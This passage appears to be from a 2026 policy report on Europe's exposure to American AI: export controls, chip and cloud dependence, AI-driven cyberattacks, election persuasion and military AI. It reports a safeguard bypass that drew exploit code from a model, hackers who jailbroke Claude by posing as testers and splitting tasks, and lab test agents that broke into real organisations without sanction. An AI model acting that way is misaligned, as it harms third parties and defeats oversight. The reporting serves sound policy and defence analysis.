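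The directive did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. European customers lost the best model Anthropic sold but could still use its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

The government's letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic later traced the decision to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could do all of this too. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw, but it did name the models it had tested. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s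 return* also mentions a fear, reported from anonymous sources, that a Chinese-linked group might reach Mythos through the flaw.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. On 30 June it lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. It had also trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic later promised American agencies earlier access to its most advanced models and a share of its computing power for their own tests.

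European politicians reacted quickly. The Commission warned on 14 June that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners. Virkkunen added the next day that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Politicians who agree on little else, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, called for European independence in AI, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

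The directive is strong evidence that Washington can cut off a model within hours and may not exempt its allies. American organisations also got Mythos 5 back first. But the directive is weak evidence of coercion, because the stated reason was a security flaw and Washington asked nothing of Europe in return for lifting the order. The motive matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to prepare for accidents or for blackmail, although a hospital whose software fails is harmed either way.

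ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, more than three months after the first offer. The White House restrictions had complicated the negotiations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Anthropic had already released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, to vetted partners on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), but ENISA did not receive it.

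A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the British institute did not get version 5.1 either. If this is right, weak institutions can't be the whole explanation, because the most capable testing body in Europe was also left out. It is unclear whether Anthropic or Washington made that decision. ENISA is also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which gives it a second source of frontier AI. But OpenAI is subject to the same American export laws.

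### Restrictions on chips

The Biden administration tried to ration chips by country. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 let 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Norway and ten EU members, buy almost freely. The other 17 EU members, including Poland, Austria, Portugal and the three Baltic states, each faced a national cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips up to 2027, although large approved companies could build beyond it.

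The cap would have affected few of these countries in the short term, since it was about 13 times the number of chips that Mistral used to train Large 4. The more serious effect was to divide the EU's single market, since it would have given investors in very large data centres a reason to choose Germany over Poland. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

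The regulation that rescinded it also introduced new controls, which took effect on 19 November and target Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, says the controls are meant to stop customers from getting around existing restrictions. Five more countries now need licences to buy chips, none of them in Europe.

European data centres still have to comply with part of the regulation. An operator needs an American licence to provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This applies even if the operator already has the chips, because the regulation treats a change to a prohibited use as a new transfer. Existing operators above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

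WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department can now also send individual companies letters requiring licences for specified items going to particular persons or destinations. Such a letter could stop deliveries to one European buyer without any public rule against Europe. WilmerHale doubts that the department has legal authority for everything in the regulation, especially controlling computing as a service. A European operator could challenge the regulation in court, but would have to find other chips in the meantime.

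### Cloud services and the International Criminal Court

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about 70 per cent of the European cloud market. They store email, documents and databases as well as running AI, so losing their services would do much more immediate damage than losing a single AI model. If Europeans did lose access, the most likely cause would be US sanctions, which forbid Americans to provide services to named people or organisations.

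In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. News reports in May said that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection.

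These accounts are compatible. Khan lost his account, the court kept its services, and the only remaining dispute is who decided to cut him off. The case shows that sanctions against one person can cut off that person's work email in a European city without the host government having any say, but not that an American company will shut down a European institution on command.

### A hospital group that loses its model overnight

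A hypothetical group of hospitals with 2,000 doctors loses its American AI model one Friday night when the supplier disables it. Until then, the model drafted 20 letters a day for each doctor, saving two minutes per letter. It also ranked scans by urgency and helped programmers maintain the records system.

The patient records are safe, because the hospitals keep them on their own machines. But from the next full working day the doctors write their own letters, which takes an extra 1,333 hours a day, the equivalent of losing about 167 doctors working eight-hour days. Radiologists go back to reading scans in the order they arrive, and some urgent ones wait longer.

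If only the newest model is unavailable, as in June 2026, the hospitals can switch to an older one from the same company within hours, if their software allows it. If every American service is unavailable, they need an open-weight model or a European supplier, and how much capability they lose depends on the task. Even models well behind the frontier can write letters easily, and Mistral Large 4 does best on office tasks, so the doctors might hardly notice the change. The programmers would notice, because if Europe's models are 6 to 12 months behind, a programmer who could give the American model a four-hour job could trust the replacement only with jobs of between half an hour and just over two hours.

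The hospitals would also need hardware. Suppose each letter uses 2,500 tokens (pieces of words) of notes and 500 tokens of finished text. At the prices on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the letters cost $1,600 a day, or $400,000 over 250 working days. A server with eight recent Nvidia chips, enough to run a compressed version of Mistral Large 4, costs several hundred thousand dollars. A reserve system would therefore cost about as much as a year of the service it backs up, plus staff and electricity. Hospitals that waited for an emergency to order American chips would be competing with everyone else for them, and the United States might already have stopped selling them.

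Checking the new model might take longer than installing it. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to review data-handling restrictions, validation procedures and sector rules before they switch. The letters could resume in a day or so if staff had already tested a reserve model, but several weeks seems more realistic if they hadn't. Replacing the model that ranks scans would be harder, because EU law treats software that guides diagnosis as a medical device, and a new model could need a new assessment that takes months.

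### Portability, contracts and local hosting

The EU has made it easier to leave a cloud provider. Under the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, a provider can demand no more than two months' notice and must normally complete the switch within 30 days. Switching fees become illegal on 12 January 2027. These rights help a customer who wants a cheaper supplier or is worried about the future, but they depend on the old supplier being able to help with the move, which it could not do if an order cut off service immediately. The right to switch also covers the customer's data but not the supplier's model. If the hospitals had paid to adapt a closed model to their own letters, they could take the letters but would have to start again with another model.

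Contracts have a similar weakness, because no American company can promise to break American law. Microsoft promised in April 2025 to go to court against any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. That promise is useful, but a lawsuit takes time. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the June directive but still complied that night. The most useful contract terms take effect before a crisis, such as regular copies of all data in a usable format and permission to test other companies' models on the same work.

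Local hosting protects a customer only if it changes who controls the system. An American company's data centre in Frankfurt keeps the data in Europe, but the company must still obey the US government. Buying Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft did not help in June either, because the model became unavailable on those platforms too. A European company that runs American software under licence is safer, but only until it needs an update. The best protection is an open-weight model on machines that a European organisation owns. The owner must then secure and maintain the model and add the safeguards its developer would otherwise provide, which would be hard for a small hospital. Larger European projects to build frontier models would take years, so they could not help in the first weeks of a cutoff.

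### Would suppliers lose too much?

American companies earn a great deal in Europe, so many people doubt that Washington would let them lose that revenue. The June case partly supports this doubt. The controls lasted only 18 days, during which Anthropic's customers looked for alternatives. Several outlets attributed the reversal to industry complaints and fear of foreign competition, but The Next Web notes that this was their analysis, not an official explanation. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that the order damaged the administration's own campaign to sell American AI abroad. Europe could also retaliate, for example by withholding ASML's chipmaking machines.

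But the government decides, while the companies bear most of the loss. Anthropic thought the order unjustified and had strong commercial reasons to resist it, yet its European customers lost access within hours. Narrow measures also cost the companies very little. Microsoft lost no significant revenue over one prosecutor's email account, and the same is probably true of Anthropic and the version that ENISA did not get. A complete cutoff of Europe seems very unlikely as long as the alliance survives. Short interruptions and delayed access are much more likely, since both happened in 2026.

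Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) expects different countries to systematically receive different versions of the same American models, with some getting delayed or weaker access. There is some evidence for this, as Washington asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, according to the German broadcaster DW. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen warned on 30 November that if Europe relies on foreign AI, "others will decide what we get", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*.

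So far, lasting restrictions have mainly affected models with dangerous cyber abilities, and there is a reasonable safety argument for restricting those. Fable 5.2, a later version of the public model that Washington blocked in June, is on general sale. If lasting restrictions spread to ordinary models, European companies would always be using older AI than their American competitors. American suppliers might lose few customers, because the older models would probably still be better than anything made in Europe.

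## Cyberattacks and influence operations, and the defences against them

A rival could use AI models with strong cyber abilities to attack European ministries, hospitals and power companies. European defenders want the same models to find weaknesses in their own systems.

In a serious cyberattack, the attacker finds a way into a network, obtains passwords, moves from machine to machine and finally steals, changes or blocks something. Skilled people used to do most of this by hand, which limited how many targets even a large intelligence service could attack at once. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, can now do much of this work.

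In July 2026, an anonymous developer published ARTEX, a free program for testing an organisation's security that connects an AI model to ordinary hacking tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* describes an FBI warning that some attackers using ARTEX went from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and that even small groups could run several campaigns at once.

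Automation also makes attacks worthwhile at much lower success rates. A Chinese espionage group that the security firm CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and got into at least nine, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. That is about one confirmed success in 22 targets. Another group, which Microsoft links to China, targeted more than 2,250 customers of a single backup service and broke into at least 162, or about one in 14. Success rates this low would be a poor use of human specialists' time, but software can try another target with very little extra work.

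Most of these attackers did not need a frontier model. Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, were the most common on the attackers' machines that the FBI analysed. International Business Times UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the weaknesses were old and the tools gave attackers speed, persistence and low cost, but no new abilities. A rival therefore doesn't need a lead in AI to harm a badly defended European organisation. A lead would matter most against well-defended targets, such as military networks.

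Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. They have some advantages, because the maker of a program has its source code and can test it before release. A single correction can then protect every customer, but only once they install it.

### Which side gets a new model first

Suppose a new model can find 1,000 unknown flaws in the software that European power companies use, and defenders get it five months before attackers do. If defenders can remove half the remaining flaws every two months, about 180 are left when attackers get the model. If halving the number takes six months, about 560 are left. If attackers get the model first, they can choose from all 1,000 flaws, and defenders don't know where to look. Attackers also learn where a flaw is from the published patch, so an organisation that installs the patch late may be in more danger than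 before anyone found the flaw.

Britain's AI Security Institute estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that defenders now have a head start of roughly 4 to 7 months over attackers who rely on open-weight models. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks and tested it on longer simulated attacks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from nearly seven months earlier on the longer attacks. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

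The comparison does not show how soon open models will match the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April. The NCSC expects that open models will reach cyber abilities comparable to those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra during 2027, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

ENISA first tested a Mythos model five months after Mythos Preview was announced, a delay about as long as defenders' whole head start. That head start only helps against attackers who wait for a public download. A government with its own frontier laboratory could use a model before anyone abroad knew it existed, and European defenders would then start later than the attacker.

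### What the British tests measured

AISI tests how well models can attack simulated computer networks, called "ranges". One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

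Zero Energy is a much harder cyber range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI announced that two had, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

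| Range | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 attempts. Sol, a somewhat older model from the same company, failed completely, which is the best evidence that a lead in AI can matter against a hardened network.

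Like METR, the institute measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, in this case hacking tasks at 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Doubling every 8 months means growing about 2.8 times in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months means growing about 5.9 times. The models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

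Only six of the tasks behind these estimates take an expert eight hours or more, and for most tasks the institute relied on experts' guesses about the time needed. It also capped the computing used per task, which understates what recent models can do. The firm Lyptus Research independently estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The exact figure is uncertain, but a doubling time of less than a year seems well supported.

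A range is easier to attack than a real company in several ways. The Last Ones had no security staff, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. These differences matter more in longer attacks. If each of 32 steps had a 5 per cent chance of alerting someone who then stopped the attack, only about 19 per cent of otherwise successful attacks would still succeed.

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no people or AI responding to alarms. The testers had also switched off one of Windows' protections, and the software lacked the latest security updates. Mathur points out in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error let the models start further inside the network than the institute had intended, though without any passwords. OpenAI's safeguards, which ordinary customers can't remove, were also off.

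*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI security, reports other tests that used real software and hardware. The model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none at the highest level of difficulty. The NCSC's Peter Haigh thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, but he does not claim that they could evade a good security team.

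### State attack, crime or failed test

In November 2025 Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that hackers had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic believes the hackers work for the Chinese state. They told Claude that it was helping a security firm with a legitimate test, and split the work into pieces that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

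Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report from an American defence contractor, treats this case as the point where AI changed from assisting hackers to doing the hacking. According to Anthropic, however, Claude's results sometimes included passwords that did not work or public information presented as secret, so the hackers still had to check them. Anthropic could follow the campaign because the hackers used Claude on Anthropic's own service. If they had run a downloaded model on their own machines, no AI company would have had a record of the campaign.

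In 2026 AI laboratories' own agents broke into real organisations. Hugging Face was attacked in July and disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Until then Hugging Face could reasonably have suspected criminals or a foreign state. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

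Even the British government's testers, at AISI, reported that agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber test. A foreign government that traced those agents to London might have wrongly concluded that Britain intended the action.

Cyberattacks were already hard to attribute. After an attack on Polish wind and solar farms in December 2025, the security firm ESET pointed to Russian military intelligence, while the Polish agency CERT Polska saw signs of a group that Western governments link to a different Russian service, the FSB. AI removes some of the remaining clues. Investigators often recognise a group by its tools and habits, but Chinese and North Korean state hackers now use ARTEX, an AI hacking program that criminals also use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive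 Framework*.

On 22 October, the European Commission detected a cyberattack that reportedly disrupted its personnel systems for more than 10 days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). Four weeks later, its spokesperson confirmed that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool but would not say who they were (Help Net Security, 2026, *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems*). The Commission suspects a group backed by China, according to a Euronews report of 23 November (2026, *China-backed hackers suspected behind EU Commission cyberattack*).

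A government under attack can isolate its systems and repair them without knowing who is responsible. Before it retaliates, it should at least ask the main laboratories whether one of their tests has escaped. But the Hugging Face case suggests that a laboratory may need days to find out, and a hostile state could falsely describe a deliberate attack as a failed test. The government could distinguish the two only by examining the logs, which a foreign laboratory might refuse to share.

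### Persuasion and European elections

A rival could also use AI to change how Europeans vote. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result is more interesting because many researchers who study persuasion only ask people whether they have changed their minds.

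Hackenburg also led *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, an earlier AISI study that *Science* published in December 2025. It tested how well 19 models could persuade nearly 77,000 people in Britain across more than 700 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, but tailoring its arguments to the individual helped much less. The models persuaded mainly by presenting many factual claims, and the most persuasive versions tended to be less accurate.

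The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, whereas a foreign campaign has to get people's attention first, and most seem to fail at this. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024) counted only 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in that year's British election and 11 in the European and French elections combined. It found no evidence that they had changed a result. In Moldova, the pro-European governing party kept its majority in September 2025 despite a large Russian effort that included buying votes.

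Romania is the strongest case for the view that influence operations can sway elections. Călin Georgescu, a little-known candidate friendly to Russia, won the first round of the presidential election in November 2024 with about 23 per cent of the vote. Intelligence documents described a coordinated campaign for him on TikTok, and the constitutional court annulled the election. But nobody has shown how many votes the campaign won, and the Romanian outlet Snoop reported that a domestic party had paid for part of the promotion. The annulment seriously harmed Romanian democracy, whoever was behind the videos.

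So the experiments show a strong effect on people who are already listening, but the elections give little evidence that foreign campaigns reach enough of them. Chatbots could provide that audience, because people already go to them with questions. Luettgau and colleagues estimated in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) that about 13 per cent of eligible British voters had used a chatbot to inform their choice in 2024, and found that chatbots informed people about as well as web searches did. But a government that controlled a popular chatbot could slant its answers slightly. There is no good evidence that any state has done this in a European election.

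The EU's main answer to foreign influence is the European Democracy Shield, which the Commission presented in November 2025. Its European Centre for Democratic Resilience lets member states share warnings about foreign campaigns, though they don't have to take part. The Shield also supports fact-checkers and plans a common procedure for incidents on large online platforms. The Shield is a policy programme without penalties, so enforcement depends on other laws, above all the Digital Services Act, which allows fines on platforms of up to 6 per cent of turnover. Since October 2025 EU law has also banned foreign sponsors from buying political adverts in the three months before an election. These measures work best against public posts and adverts, which researchers can see, and would do less against a slanted chatbot because its conversations are private.

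### Europe's cyber defences in December 2026

European agencies have begun to get the models they need to find security flaws. The next difficulty is fixing so many of them. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned in October 2025 that AI would reveal more weaknesses than organisations could handle, according to The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'*. The NCSC now advises organisations to install security updates within hours rather than days. But a hospital can't restart its equipment that often, and a grid operator will want to test an update before installing it.

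Britain wants to automate some of its cyber defence. Its planned National Cyber Shield is due to receive an initial £60 million, and a new centre for dealing with vulnerabilities £70 million, according to The News International's *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years*. Under the plan, some AI agents would look for weaknesses and others would respond to attacks as they happened. Rik Ferguson of the security firm Forescout supports the idea but warns that in medical and industrial systems the wrong automatic response can do as much damage as the attack, according to Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*. It would be sensible to let such agents isolate an office laptop on their own but require human approval before they disconnect a ventilator or a substation.

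The EU relies mostly on legal duties. The NIS2 directive covers medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, health and public administration. They must manage their cyber risks, keep backups, plan for emergencies and send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about a serious incident. The most important organisations risk fines of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Member states had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, but in May 2025 the Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of them. If an attacker needs only three hours, a 24-hour warning helps other organisations more than the first victim.

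Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report within 24 hours any flaw in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. From December 2027, new connected products must meet security requirements, and manufacturers must normally provide security updates for at least five years.

The Act will do little for old equipment, which attackers targeted this autumn. In October they heated refrigerators in about 350 to 700 French supermarkets, and in November they did the same in at least six other countries, setting some freezers to 50°C. The manufacturer, Danfoss, said that most of the French systems that failed were older models that no longer received updates, according to Hindustan Times' *Europe supermarket cyberattacks*. Nearly 5,000 Danfoss systems were reachable from the internet in the week before the November attacks. Investigators have not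 said whether the attackers used AI, but disconnecting the controllers from the internet would have been a good defence either way.

Some attacks will succeed whatever the law requires, so essential services need a way to continue without their computers. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers drove to the substations and restored it by hand within hours. Grid companies that have automated their substations and reduced their staff might find this harder. After a ransomware attack in May 2021, Irish hospitals went back to paper and kept urgent care going, but they cancelled many appointments, and the health service needed four months to restore all its servers.

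In November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took several services offline after a cyberattack, but pensions and benefits continued as normal, according to Pylas (2026), in *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*. Daily Sabah's *Cyberattack on UK's pensions department 'enabled' by AI* reports that the prime minister said the speed and nature of the attack indicated the use of AI tools, though investigators had not finished their work.

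### Whether attack or defence gains more

For new software, AI should help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because manufacturers can use the best available model to find and fix flaws in every version before selling it. Whitehouse expects a "painful correction" and then a much better situation than today's. But companies also use AI to write far more software, which brings new flaws, and software updates can't stop employees from believing convincing emails. About 60 per cent of intrusions in ENISA's 2025 figures began with phishing, according to ITPro's *Foreign states ramp up cyber attacks on EU*.

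Over the next few years, AI will probably help attackers more than defenders. Attackers can use a new model the day they get it, while defenders have to find flaws, write patches and persuade thousands of organisations to install them. The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It tells Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, and considers China the state best placed to carry one out, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. Old industrial equipment will stay vulnerable for longer, because its owners may not replace it for decades.

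The argument that defenders will have the advantage in the long run also depends on their getting the best models no later than attackers do. If a rival kept a much better model to itself, it could continue to find flaws that European models missed, even in fully updated networks. European operators would then have to rely on precautions that also work against unknown flaws, such as keeping critical controls off the internet and training staff to run them by hand.

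## Conventional war against an opponent with better military AI

Unlike hacking, which can do damage with software alone, conventional war depends on soldiers, aircraft, shells and factories. AI can help an army find the enemy, choose targets, give orders, attack and replace its losses faster, but a shortage of people, equipment or supplies can cancel the gain.

A lead in frontier AI doesn't translate directly into a lead on the battlefield either. The software that steers a drone into a tank has to run on a small chip inside the drone, so it is much smaller than the models at the top of the Artificial Analysis index. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that military AI matters when it lowers the cost of destroying an enemy's most valuable equipment, and that regulators who watch only the largest models will miss the systems most likely to do this. If so, even without a frontier laboratory, Russia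 could have better military AI than most European armies because it has more drones and more experience using them.

### Finding the enemy

AI can compare satellite pictures, radar returns and intercepted radio signals much faster than human analysts can, but it can't analyse what no sensor has recorded. Everts and Scazzieri count 29 European satellites for surveillance and electronic intelligence, against 241 American ones, in *Defending Europe, Deterring Russia* (EU Institute for Security Studies, 2026). A better model would extract more information from the data those 29 satellites collect, but it would not give Europe more satellite coverage of the Baltic during an attack.

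Forces trying to hide can use AI too. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, examines hiding against finding, quantity against quality, central against dispersed command, and cyber offence against defence. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the RAND team expects "fog of war machines", software that plans deception. It would move decoys, generate false radio traffic and time troop movements to coincide with gaps in satellite coverage.

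The team's mathematical argument is that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. The argument is limited, because a commander needs only a good enough answer, which approximate methods often give. Still, armies already try to make this task harder for their opponents. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that Chinese troops learn to change how their vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors and to feed false data to an opponent's AI. Russia mixes decoys into its drone raids on Ukraine. A European army with worse AI than its opponent could use the same methods fairly cheaply.

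### Choosing targets and giving orders

The best-known military AI for targeting is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, which combines sensor data and points out possible threats. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an American corps using Maven had matched the targeting work of the 2003 Iraq campaign with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. In a 2025 exercise, the same corps approved AI-assisted strikes in under 30 seconds, according to Freethink's *Cheap AI is causing a power shift in the world’s militaries*.

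A headquarters that finds more targets needs more munitions to strike them. American forces fired more than 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles in the 2026 war against Iran, and replacing them will take about ten years at the current production rate of about 85 a year. Finding targets faster also leaves less time to catch mistakes. If a system proposes 1,000 targets a day and is right about 95 per cent of them, 50 are wrong, and an officer who has 30 seconds to check each target will probably miss many of the errors.

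According to CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, AI can reduce the time a staff needs for a decision from days to minutes. The paper recommends smaller headquarters because an enemy can disrupt large central ones with jamming, cyberattacks and missiles. NATO's doctrine of "mission command" already favours dispersed decisions. A senior commander sets the aim and the acceptable risk, and local units decide how to proceed.

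Burdette's team concludes that mission command will survive AI because headquarters is constrained mainly by a lack of information. A platoon in a wood knows things that headquarters doesn't, and jamming may stop it from passing them on, however good the software at headquarters is. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) questions whether all the principles of mission command can apply to machines. Mission command depends on junior officers who have practised acting without orders, which takes years of training.

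### Numbers against quality

Cheap autonomous weapons may change the balance between large and good forces more than anything else. ScienceBlog describes an example from the RAND report in which 300 excellent fighter jets meet 950 cheaper drones. The calculation uses equations from the First World War, known as Lanchester's square law. Let *A* be the number of jets and *B* the number of drones, while *a* and *b* are the rates at which each jet and each drone destroys opponents:

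change in *A* = −*b*·*B*

change in *B* = −*a*·*A*

It follows that *a*·*A*² − *b*·*B*² stays constant throughout the battle, so the side with the larger product of effectiveness and squared numbers wins. If 300 jets fight 950 drones and each jet is nine times as effective as a drone, the jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' strength is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 304 left. The ratio of nine comes from Germany's Me 262 jet against the American Mustang, and the RAND team thinks it is about the largest advantage anyone could have over a capable opponent.

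The drone force could also be cheaper. The report estimates that a piloted Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter, so 950 robotic fighters would cost about as much as 202 J-20s.

But the square law assumes that every aircraft can keep attacking the enemy. If the battle breaks up into separate duels, strength is effectiveness multiplied by numbers. That gives the jets 2,700 and the drones 950, so the jets win easily. Numbers therefore matter most when the drones can coordinate. AI would have to provide that coordination, and the opponent would try to prevent it by jamming.

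### What the war in Ukraine has shown

Most of the small drones at the front in Ukraine still have human pilots. The most useful autonomous feature so far lets a drone fly the last stretch to a target its pilot has chosen, after jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst in Washington, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. If that is right, one such drone can replace about five ordinary ones, though fog, trees and camouflage can still hide the target from its camera.

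Russia also attacks Ukrainian cities with long-range, Iranian-designed Shahed-type drones. In the largest raid, on 13–14 May 2026, it launched 1,567 drones and 56 missiles, according to Kyiv Independent's *Record number of Ukrainian drones launched at Russia* (2026). Ukraine's General Staff publishes the share that Ukrainian defences stop. The figures below come from UA.NEWS's *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) and UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*.

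| Period in 2026 | Drones launched | All stopped | Propeller drones stopped | Jet-powered drones stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 6,473 | 75% | 89% | 66% |
| 22–28 November | More than 1,900 | 83% | 91% | 77% |

The November figures include decoys, so the two rows are not fully comparable, and nobody outside the Ukrainian forces can check them. Still, they show how quickly both sides adapt. Russia switched to faster drones, which made up nearly 60% of those launched in the November week, and Ukraine got better at stopping them. That week, about 255 jet-powered drones got past the defences, compared with roughly 70 of all other kinds.

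The Ukrainian expert Bohdan Dolintse claims in UNN's *Ukraine intercepts up to 99% of Russian attack drones* (2026) that Russia planned to build at least 3,000 jet-powered drones a month by the end of the year, though he doesn't know whether its factories can make that many. The rates in the table imply that Russia launched about 3,900 in October, so it either had a stockpile or built more than the planned minimum.

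Drone attackers have an advantage over the defenders of any large territory. Russia claimed to have shot down 1,336 Ukrainian drones in one night in mid-November. Thomas Withington of the British institute RUSI said in AP's *Russia says it shot down record 1,336 Ukrainian drones in overnight attacks* (2026) that, as a rule of thumb, 10 per cent get through. He explained that most air defences were designed to stop aircraft and ballistic missiles, so they struggle with small, low-flying drones.

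### The cost of stopping 300 drones

Estimates of the price of a propeller-driven Shahed drone vary, but Yasir Atalan and Benjamin Jensen used about $35,000 in *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* (2025). An American Patriot PAC-3 interceptor missile costs roughly $4 million in US Army budgets. The Ukrainian manufacturer Wild Hornets reportedly sells its Sting interceptor drone, which rams its target or explodes beside it, for about $2,500. The table assumes that every missile hits and that half of the interceptor drones do.

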